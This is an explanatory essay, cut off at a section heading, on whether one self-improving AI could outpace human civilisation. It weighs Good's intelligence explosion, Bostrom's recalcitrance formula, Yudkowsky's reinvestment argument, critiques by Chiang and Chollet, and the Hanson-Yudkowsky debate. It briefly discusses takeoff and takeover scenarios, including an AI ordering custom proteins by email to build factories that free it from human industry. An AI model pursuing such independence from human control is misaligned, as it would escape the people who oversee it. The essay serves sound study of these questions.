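# Whether one self-improving mind can outpace many minds improving together, and whether progress needs outside perspectives

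## The question and the terms it turns on

A person alive today can do far more than a person who lived 10,000 years ago, with much the same brain. She can cross an ocean in a day and survive an infection that would have killed her ancestor. Almost all of the difference comes from other people's work, including antibiotics she did not discover and could not make, aircraft that thousands of engineers worked on, and the dozen years her teachers spent passing on what earlier people had found out. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it matches human beings, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that cultural change has done much more than genetic change to raise human abilities in the recent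 past, because genetic change in humans is slow.

Artificial intelligence might break this pattern, because engineers can edit a program in ways that nobody can edit a brain, and a sufficiently capable program could edit itself. Could a single mind of that sort improve itself faster than everyone else combined? And does any mind, or humanity as a whole, need others who think differently to keep advancing? The two questions can have different answers, since a mind might outpace the world for a while and then get stuck because it lacked something it could not produce itself.

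In a short piece titled *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. If so, a better brain would speed up everything else. The 10,000-year comparison does not refute this, because it shows only that ability rose enormously while brains stayed the same. Brains therefore did not determine what level people could reach, but they may well have limited how fast people reached it.

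### Good's argument and its lone designer

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a break with the human pattern in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in machine capability that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

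The argument works only if the design step repeats, which Good left implicit. Ord (2026) makes this explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each must be better than the last at AI research specifically. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement and uses the term very broadly, to cover both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. The term also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off. Evidence that AI helps to build AI is therefore evidence of recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, but it is not by itself evidence of an explosion, let alone one inside a single mind.

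Good compared his machine with "any man", meaning people taken one at a time. That comparison makes sense for chess but is odd for machine design, because no single person designs a modern computer. Chip designers, toolmakers, programmers and mathematicians do it together, using instruments and theories that they mostly inherited. A machine could beat each of them individually and still fall short of all of them together, in which case it would be a great help to them but would not yet set off an intelligence explosion. Good's conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that the machine either surpasses the whole body of people and tools that produced it or can take over their work by running in enough copies.

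Good also pictured a lone machine in other papers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point. Good (1962) imagined starting with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving up at much greater expense to that of a human baby, and then reaching "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, so even this solitary genius would start by learning from those who came before it. Although Good's argument follows a single machine, he did not insist on a single designer, and he expected ultra-intelligent machines, in the plural, to design all the later ones.

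### One mind, and what it would have to outrun

"Single mind" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is one brain or one running program, with one memory and one train of thought, such as Einstein at his desk or one copy of a chatbot working on one problem.

"One mind" can also mean one AI model that runs as many copies. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Unlike people, such copies can start from an identical memory, and if they are alike enough they can pool the raw learning signal, so that what one copy learns adjusts all the others. Whether such a group is one mind or many is disputed. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open research question how much, if anything, a homogeneous collective gains from working as a group.

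Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated corporations that would act as "group agents", with aims and a picture of the world distinct from those of their members. Ordinary companies already have these to a small degree. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* describes them as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

How surprising the claim is depends on the reading. If one program, running alone, redesigned itself until it outpaced humanity, that would be unprecedented. If a company outpaced the rest of humanity using a vast number of AI copies, a large staff and a supply chain across several continents, that would be more like an extreme case of a well-organized group pulling ahead of its rivals, which is familiar. Someone can consistently reject the claim about the program and accept the one about the company.

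"Outpace" can also mean either improving at a faster rate or reaching a higher level. Suppose the rest of the world has 1,000 units of capability and adds 3 percent a year, while a machine starts with 1 unit and doubles every year. The machine grows at a faster rate from the start, but it takes a little more than ten years to reach a higher level than the rest of the world. If it stops growing at 500 units, it never reaches that level.

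A "faster rate" can mean faster relative growth or faster absolute growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it counts the same as going from 2 to 3. In the invented example, the machine's relative growth is faster from the start, but in the first year it adds 1 unit while the world adds 30. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that an explosion will happen, also stresses that fast growth matters only if it lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model from that period projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Ord, who takes explosive growth more seriously, agrees that something would probably stop it before the growth equations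 reached infinity. They disagree about where it would level off, and Ord replies that the plateau might still be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

Any standard that compares machines with humans also changes over time, because people become more capable when their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd conclusion: humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. To avoid this, their working definition limits the humans to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This works as a definition of superintelligence, but it is too lenient a test of whether one mind can outpace everyone else, because everyone else now has AI too, and whatever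 the leading system publishes or sells makes its competitors more capable.

### Channels of improvement

Genewein and colleagues identify three channels through which a mind, or a population of minds, can get better. They do this by matching the ways AI might improve itself to the processes that made humans more capable.

Genewein and colleagues call changes to the design itself genetic. The biological evolution of the brain is the human example. The AI example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries different layouts for a neural network and keeps those that perform well. Humans have had almost no deliberate control over such changes, whereas an AI system could have rapid, fine-grained access to its own code. They therefore think genetic changes could matter far more for machines than they have for people since *Homo sapiens* first appeared.

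The memetic channel consists of accumulated knowledge and tools, and is named after "meme" in its older sense of a unit of culture. A textbook belongs here because it saves readers from having to rediscover what it contains. The AI example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. Its basic design stayed fixed. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure looked ahead from those suggestions to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. The network was then trained on the results, so the next search started from better suggestions. Genewein and colleagues class AlphaZero with cultural evolution because what passed from round to round was data.

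AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so knowledge can evidently accumulate inside one system, at least where the rules of a game determine who has won. This example counts slightly against the view that culture requires many minds.

Division of labor is the cooperative channel. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to stay alive, even with every relevant scientific text on his shelf. Specialists free up resources that support a larger group, which has room for narrower specialists, so the gains can compound. An AI counterpart would be a team in which one agent writes software and another tests it. For now the specialization is often superficial, because the agents are frequently one generalist model under different instructions, and the gain comes mostly from doing things in parallel. Genewein and colleagues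 see arguments both for and against division of labor playing a larger role in future.

Good's machine improves through changes to its design, while the person in the 10,000-year comparison owes her advantage to inherited knowledge and other people's labor. Much of the argument over self-improving AI is about whether design changes, once they can be made deliberately and quickly, would contribute more than the inherited knowledge and shared labor that produced nearly all human progress.

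### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, sorts the possible results by how they exceed human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes the three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organizing them better improves it. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an EA Forum glossary entry, Bostrom requires the whole to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, however long the animals take.

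The forms suit different tasks. In the reading guide's example, a person searching the internet for a fact would find it in a tenth of the time if she worked ten times as fast, while ten people searching side by side might finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom calls the tasks that a form handles well its direct reach. He holds that the forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others.

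The guide also suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable collective can, and at least as well, because it doesn't spend time and effort communicating. It then offers the counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and so think more productively than one person could. But perhaps a single fast mind could adopt different approaches at different times. Whether it could is one of the main points in dispute, and the answer depends on what other minds provide.

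### What can come only from outside

An outside perspective, in the sense used here, is something that a mind cannot supply from within. It comes in three kinds.

New data is information about the world that the mind does not have and cannot deduce from what it already knows. For example, an astronomer cannot work out the brightness of a star that nobody has observed just by thinking.

An independent check is a test of the mind's conclusions that is not subject to the same mistakes. If two accountants learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, each will approve the other's books. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors, and adding more accountants who learned the same rule does not cancel them.

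A different representation is another way of setting up a problem, in which steps that were hard or invisible become easy. When Descartes described curves by equations, geometers could use algebra, without any new measurements, to answer questions they had been unable to settle with ruler and compass.

Each kind roughly corresponds to one of the obstacles to AI progress that Genewein and colleagues list. They describe a "data wall", where developers run short of good training material, and an "evaluation problem", where self-improvement stalls because nobody can produce reliable feedback fast enough, especially on work beyond human ability. Their "abstraction barrier" is the possibility that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw experience.

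Only some of this requires another mind. A telescope can supply data and a proof-checking program can supply a check, and neither is a mind. So even if minds need input from the world, they may not need other minds. That need looks most plausible for representations, since it is hard to say where a new way of seeing a problem would come from if not from someone or something that sees it differently. But a mind might also come up with one by itself, as Descartes presumably did, though he had other people's geometry and algebra to work with.

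### Four positions

Solitary self-improvement is the view that a single mind, most likely an AI system, could repeatedly redesign itself or its successor and so outpace everyone else. Collective improvement is the view, defended in an essay by the fiction writer Ted Chiang, that whole populations become more capable through shared knowledge, tools, specialization and exchange. The need for unlike minds is the view that any mind or civilization eventually stalls without others that think differently, and that an alternative intelligence, one different in kind from existing human minds, could provide what people lack. The enhancement of human minds is the view that people should raise their own mental ability through education, drugs, devices, embryo selection or gene editing, rather than leave progress to machines.

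## The case that one mind can improve itself faster than everyone else

Writing, science and the computer each made later inventions easier, but nobody has been able to use those gains to build a bigger or faster human brain. Yudkowsky (2013) bases the case for solitary self-improvement on this fact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI could use its own work to make its mind larger, faster or better designed, and he calls the mental ability gained this way "returns on cognitive reinvestment". People got from the plow to the Moon without such reinvestment, so he expects a mind capable of it to advance much faster than people ever have.

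Yudkowsky argues that whether one self-improving mind can outpace many depends on how much each round of investment returns and how soon the next round can begin. He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, only to illustrate these two quantities. Physicists describe a reactor by k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows on its own if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k among the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

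Small, quick improvements can add up to more than a large, slow one. An AI that improved its ability by 0.1 percent every hour, with each gain building on the last, would multiply its ability by more than 6,000 in a year, provided the gains did not run out. A single investment that took a year could multiply its ability by 100 and still achieve far less. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its software and rent existing processors first, and to build chip factories only when it has no quicker option.

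Yudkowsky's main evidence that the gains would continue is human evolution. Natural selection cannot plan, yet it got from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* and then to modern humans without needing ten times as long for each new step. He argues that if blind trial and error found improvements at a steady pace, a designer that became cleverer with each improvement should find them faster and faster. He predicts that a self-improving AI without outside help will either get stuck early or start growing very rapidly, and he thinks outcomes in between are unlikely. But without a unit for mental ability, nobody can show that the evolutionary steps were equally large, and Yudkowsky admits that this part of his argument involves some hand-waving.

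Yudkowsky also thinks the machine only has to be good at designing AI, rather than meet Good's standard of surpassing every person at everything. He guessed in 2013 that an explosion would need much more than the automated search methods of the time, but much less than a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems at once.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book puts a similar idea into a formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) rises equals optimization power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R). Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of the book, writes this as dI/dt = O/R, with O = αI + β. The term αI is the system's own effort, and β is outside effort, for instance from a team of engineers.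 Because αI grows with I, a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it smarter still.

The table shows how many months a hypothetical system needs to reach 2, 4 and 8 units of intelligence. The system starts at 1 unit, gets no outside help and at first improves at a rate of 10 percent a month. Each time its intelligence doubles, recalcitrance halves in the "falling" column and doubles in the "rising" column.

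| Intelligence reached | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 6.9 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 4 units | 13.9 months | 7.5 months | 30 months |
| 8 units | 20.8 months | 8.75 months | 70 months |

If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles every 6.9 months, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at month 10. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and they, like Ord, expect something to stop it before then. The last column comes from Benthall's objection. If recalcitrance rises along with intelligence, the system adds only 0.1 units a month forever, even as it puts in more effort. He finds this plausible because a system would probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search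 longer for others.

Bostrom expects machines at around the human level to have low recalcitrance, meaning that they would be easy to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, lists his reasons. A project can buy more hardware, and a machine that has become good at reading could absorb the whole internet. Organizations are much harder to improve, since a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. A reader's comment below the guide objected that developers would use up such easy gains on the way to human-level AI. The comment was right about the internet. Genewein and colleagues say that current systems already memorize large parts of it, so a later system cannot get that boost for the first time.

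The feedback becomes dominant at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system itself supplies most of the effort that improves it. A product can help its own makers and still be far from this point. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google made its search 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement would hardly come any sooner. The formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will reach crossover. People who disagree about takeoff disagree about how the two quantities on the formula's right-hand side will behave, and only measurements of AI research can settle that.

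### What a digital mind can do that a person cannot

Most reasons to expect machines to improve quickly are facts about computers. Engineers, or an AI system editing its own design, can test the old and new versions on the same problems and go back to the old one if the change was a mistake. People can't restore an earlier version of their brain after a failed experiment. But engineers can edit a current AI model without understanding it, because training stores most of its knowledge in billions of numbers, and they can change any of these without knowing what it does. Yudkowsky's description of the human brain as undocumented spaghetti code also fits these models fairly well.

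AI's advantage in copying is less open to doubt. A company can get a second instance of an AI model by copying a file, whereas a hospital that wants another surgeon as good as its best has to wait through years of training and may never find one. Genewein and colleagues note that the model's owners can also pause the copy, back it up or move it to a faster computer.

Machines can also share memories without loss. A person who has solved a problem has to put the solution into words, and listeners have to reconstruct it from them, while an AI can hand over the full record of what it saw and did. But a system that studies a record of another's decisions does not always learn what it would have learned by making them itself. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has been good for people, because humans can take in and pass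 on so little that they have to form deep, compact models of the world. A machine that exchanges data freely may never need such abstractions, and so may not form them.

A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person gets through a century of thought in 36.5 days. But a bacterial culture that takes 30 days to grow still takes 30 days. Suppose human researchers need 100 days for a project, 90 for thinking and 10 for waiting on experiments. The faster mind would finish the thinking in a little over two hours but still wait ten days for the experiments, so it would complete the project only about ten times as fast.

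Yudkowsky accepts that particle physicists and astronomers depend on scarce instruments, but points out that most laboratories shut down at night so people can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not what limits them. He also expects that once slow instruments became the main obstacle, people and machines would invest in faster ones, and that a smarter mind would learn more from existing data. Benthall is less hopeful, because a mind cannot collect new data just by improving its own program.

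AI research itself involves some of this waiting. Ord argues that each way of improving an AI probably has some minimum time per round, and that the ways with very short rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better. Growth would accelerate as machines took over the slow human steps, until the rounds could not get any shorter. After that, growth would be exponential at a very high rate if every round added the same percentage, or linear if every round added the same amount.

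One of Yudkowsky's own examples has been partly tested. He suggested that a machine that could work out protein structures by thought alone could soon order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories, which would free it from slow human industry. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that Genewein and colleagues class as superhuman in its single domain, now predicts protein structures, but no such factories have followed. Predicting the structures was evidently not the only hard part, though the scenario might still come true with a more general system, since AlphaFold is a narrow tool that is not designed to build anything.

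### Better minds or more minds

In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a given amount of computing power is better used for larger or faster minds than for more minds, and that better-designed minds are better still. His reasoning comes partly from computer science. One fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

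Yudkowsky's evidence about size starts with the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. When mutations made early humans' brains more efficient, brains could have shrunk, saving food without losing ability. Instead they grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Among living people, however, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition might explain part of that. Von Neumann was far more productive than his colleagues, though his brain was nowhere near twice the usual size. Yudkowsky concludes that design matters more than size, and he expects it to matter more than raw speed too.

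Yudkowsky uses a chess game as evidence about how much adding more minds helps. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine poorly, since nobody on the team could copy a skill or a half-finished analysis into anyone else's head. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and added a footnote conceding that this substantially weakens the evidence. It does, because Kasparov could use his opponents' ideas as well as his own.

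Yudkowsky also has the impression that science has sped up far less than the number of scientists has grown. If he is right, the implications for AI depend on the cause. If the remaining problems are harder, or discoveries have to come one after another, a million AI scientists would run into the same limits. But if the causes are bureaucracy, slow communication and older researchers who will not change their minds, a group of AI copies might avoid most of these problems. He favors the second kind of explanation but admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

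Yudkowsky can imagine one mind outpacing everyone else because he thinks humans work together poorly. Multiplying 7 billion people by the operations per second of one brain gives about 10²⁶ operations per second for the whole species, an enormous amount for one machine to match. He thinks the machine would have to match far less than that, because most people are not scientists, and few scientists work on the problems that would matter to a self-improving AI. Those who do spend decades learning what others already know, sleep every night and communicate by talking. He therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete.

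He gives no figure for what remains, and he may have deducted too much. Farmers, teachers and chip makers do not design AI algorithms, but the people who do could not work without them. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could earn enough to pay for what it needs with a small part of its computing power, while a human worker has to use a whole brain even for a dull job. But even if the AI could pay for its electricity this way, someone would still have to run the power station.

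### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same layout. The human brain is larger, especially at the front, and surely differs in many small ways, but only a few hundred thousand generations of evolution separate them. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on human decisions to survive. Defenders of solitary self-improvement argue that this shows a modest change in brains can bring a huge change in power, and that another modest change might do so again.

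The usual reply is that culture made most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can share what they know, so the Moon landing is a poor measure of what one human brain adds. If the decisive step was becoming able to accumulate knowledge, humans have already taken it, and an AI cannot get the same gain by repeating it.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) supports part of this reply. It reports an experiment that gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet started school or learned to read. Some tests were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, and others were social, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated or following another's gaze. The children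 and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children were right about three-quarters of the time and the apes only about a third. So the clearest advantage very young children have over apes is in the skills they need to learn from other people.

The result does not show that adult human and ape brains would be equal without culture, because toddlers' brains are still growing and the apes had to take social cues from a different species. More importantly, the children's advantage must come largely from their brains, since raising a chimpanzee in a human home does not make it learn like a human. Brains had to change before culture could accumulate. Yudkowsky describes a version of this argument in which chimpanzees with connected brains can transfer skills directly to one another, but would probably still not understand linear algebra after a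 million years.

Yudkowsky also doubts that humans have got all they can out of sharing knowledge. People cannot transfer a complete skill or make a thousand copies of Einstein, so they may be only a little way past the threshold for accumulating knowledge. He acknowledges that going from no accumulation to a little might still matter more than going from a little to a lot, but then it is odd that printing seems to have done more for civilization than writing did. A single species that crossed the threshold once is too little evidence to settle this. The comparison does support the claim that a small change in brains can have an enormous effect when it lets minds build on one another's work. It gives weaker support to the case for a mind that improves alone, because the human gains came through groups.

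### One project or the whole world

High returns might benefit everyone. Yudkowsky argues that whether one mind pulls ahead depends on whether improvements spread. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, could not import human genes, so they fell further behind.

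An intelligence explosion would be "local" if it happened inside one project. This would be more likely if AI designs differed so much that one project's improvements were useless to another, if there were few leading projects and they kept their methods secret, and if growth were very steep near the end. Yudkowsky gives an example he considers too extreme to be plausible, in which a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time. With less extreme growth, a lead of seven days might be enough. In a "global" explosion, AI systems would be similar enough to trade improvements, and each would gain more from the others than from its own work.

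Yudkowsky leans toward the local version, mainly because he expects the returns to be so large. He concedes that chess programs improved faster once their developers began to share code, which made him take the global version more seriously. Another of his reasons, that researchers were building AI in many incompatible ways, has become weaker since 2013. Genewein and colleagues describe a single prevailing approach, in which developers train a large transformer, a type of neural network, on human-made data and then refine it in further stages. An idea that works in one company's model will therefore often work in another's, if the other company learns of it.

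Humans might fall behind whether one AI system improves alone or many improve together. AI systems could share better algorithms with one another, but as Yudkowsky points out, nobody can install one in a human brain.

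## The case that improvement happens in civilizations, not in individuals

Yudkowsky thinks a machine could use its mind to build a better one, which no person has ever done. Ted Chiang expects from the same record that machines won't do it either, as he argues in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the *New Yorker* on March 31, 2021. According to de Vries's summary of the essay in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but to human civilization as a whole and not to individuals.

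According to Chiang, people who expect an intelligence explosion have to assume that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. He sees no reason to believe this. Many brilliant people have lived, and nobody knows of one who used that brilliance to become more brilliant. The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that a 50-point step makes the idea sound harder than it is. Someone with an IQ of 300 might manage to reach 301, and 50 such steps would reach 350. But that works only if the steps don't shrink. If each gain were half as big as the one before, the IQ would never pass 302.

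Chiang also compares a self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. A compiler can translate its own code. Suppose programmers have an old compiler that is slow and produces slow programs, and they write the code for a new one that produces fast programs. When they translate the new compiler with the old one, they get a compiler that produces fast programs but is itself slow. They then use it to translate its own code, which makes the compiler fast too. If they do this again, they get the same compiler, so somebody has to write a better one to improve it further.

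Cowtrix thinks the compiler analogy is quite good, and it does show that a program can work on itself without getting better forever. But a compiler applies the same method every time and must not change what the program does. An AI that does research is supposed to invent new methods, so the compiler's limit may not apply to it.

Chiang is less convincing when he doubts that anyone could raise a system's intelligence without understanding how it works, as if it had a hidden knob. Cowtrix replies that computing power is such a knob for AI. Developers have made AI models far more capable by training bigger ones on more data, and they still understand little of what goes on inside them. Chiang also compares running a program with an average programmer's ability at 100 times human speed for a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task. But the program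 can use more processors, while the person can't add a second brain. The program would still have to get those processors from somebody, and the developers who made AI this capable needed chip factories, power stations and the writing of millions of other people.

Chiang thinks improvement happens in a civilization's stock of cognitive tools. A clerk who learns Arabic numerals can do sums that would have been too hard for a Roman, though his brain is no better. People with better arithmetic can build better instruments, and then computers, and each tool makes the next one easier to invent. This process is as recursive as the one Good described, but it involves thousands of people, none of whom has to redesign their own mind.

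### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, had already made a more detailed case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it claim by claim in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He set out to test whether Chollet's arguments work, and left the full case for an explosion to his other writings.

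Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that a human brain is specialized in being human, as an octopus's brain is specialized in being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answers that the theorem gives worlds without patterns the same weight as worlds like ours.

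His example is predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 percent and reaches about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. Given a couple of hundred flips, it does almost as well as the first rule on the 73 percent coin, and it does well on other coins too. So Yudkowsky is right that one method can be more general than another in any world where the past is a guide to the future, and that nothing in the theorem makes humans the most general problem solvers possible. If the theorem ruled out machines that are better all-round problem solvers than people, it would also rule out people being better than octopuses.

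Chollet has a stronger argument about upbringing. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language or normal human abilities, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no books and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. He concludes that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilization, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much as a smart person does now. Yudkowsky replies that human brains may need company only because it was always there while they evolved. He compares this to the visual cortex, which develops badly without light even though the ability to see is not stored in light.

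He also points to Go. Human players learn it from stronger players and from a large collection of recorded games, and not even the most talented could reinvent all that alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo also started from recorded games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without them and, by playing only against itself, reached a level far above any human in three days. A single system can therefore get further on a problem than civilization has. But this result, like AlphaZero's, comes from a game with a clear winner. A program that proposes a new drug has to wait for a trial, and one that proposes a new AI design has to pay for a training run, so neither can test millions of attempts in a few days.

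Chollet argues that if brains were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his related argument that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this evidence covers too narrow a range of minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Nor could it have contained a complicated new ability that others lacked. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to build on. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. Yudkowsky's reply removes a piece of evidence against superhuman machines, but it doesn't show that a machine could improve itself for long.

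Chollet expects civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI, but he expects that AI to be no more able than an individual human to create something greater than itself. Yudkowsky questions this, arguing that people need large groups, long periods and a lot of equipment to build an AI because of how human brains work. A larger, faster mind that was specialized in programming might need much less. Yudkowsky is right that Chollet has not ruled this out, but Yudkowsky has shown only that it is possible.

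Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about bottlenecks. Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves quickly, the other parts hold it back, which is why science has advanced steadily instead of accelerating. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but notes that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. This refutes Chollet's claim that real systems never grow exponentially. It is weaker evidence that a lone mind could improve exponentially, because the world economy is perhaps the clearest example of people improving together.

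Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. Even a much smaller speedup would mean that brains were a significant bottleneck after all. But a factor of 50 would also mean that other bottlenecks had prevented 95 percent of the possible gain, which is a large part of Chollet's argument.

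### Hanson and the small innovations

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a narrower question on the blog they then shared. Hanson expects superintelligent machines and thinks growth could become very fast, but he doubts that one team or one mind would get far ahead of everybody else. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) used as a test case the closest thing he knew to a small group that used its tools to improve its tools.

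In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed a program to use computers to help people improve computers. Six years later, his team showed 1,000 computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web now uses. He understood the potential of this approach before almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on it for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it dramatically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

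Yudkowsky replied that the speed at which a group's output turns into new input explains why Engelbart failed and human brains took over the world. Engelbart's software helped people write and share documents, but they still had to do the thinking. His failure is therefore better evidence about AI that assists researchers than about AI that replaces them.

By 2011, after the two had debated again in person, Hanson had reduced the dispute to the size of the undiscovered insights into thinking. For one AI to pull far ahead, it would have to find an insight so powerful that it could search for further insights more efficiently than all the other AI teams combined, even while those teams shared their results. It would then have to do this repeatedly, or find one insight big enough to suffice alone. Hanson does not count the advantages of running on silicon or having editable code, because every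 competing team's AI would have them too. Most of the advantages in the case for solitary self-improvement belong to digital minds in general, so while they explain how machines could outpace people, they don't explain how one machine could outpace the rest.

Yudkowsky expects AI to advance through large insights. He sees human intelligence as a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than 100 little ones, and thinks the first AI with the right parts would already have a big advantage. Hanson's evidence comes mostly from the history of innovation, where many small improvements account for most of the value. He also cites the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO Yudkowsky admired for its design. Lenat concluded from it that AI needed knowledge more than a better design, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn.

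Large language models have partly confirmed both views. Hanson predicted that the abilities of future machines would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and that describes the models well. But they got their content through a general method that learns from almost any text. This is closer to the broad insight Yudkowsky expected than to Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to build a large store of knowledge. The method then spread to every leading developer, as Hanson would have expected.

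Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree on what would decide the matter. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the winner's lead in a competition, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. Some, such as whether competitors can copy each other, also distinguish a local explosion from a global one. In Hanson's account, the lead also grows if success depends on a few crucial choices or if early wins bring in resources for later ones, and it shrinks if competitors buy parts from one another.

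Hanson finds only three sudden, lasting increases in growth in the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more widely each time, and countries that industrialized late still gained a great deal. As he acknowledges, three cases are weak evidence. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he accepts that the world economy may one day double every few months instead of every 15 years. Even then, single innovations would usually be tiny compared with the whole economy.

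### Trading or rebuilding
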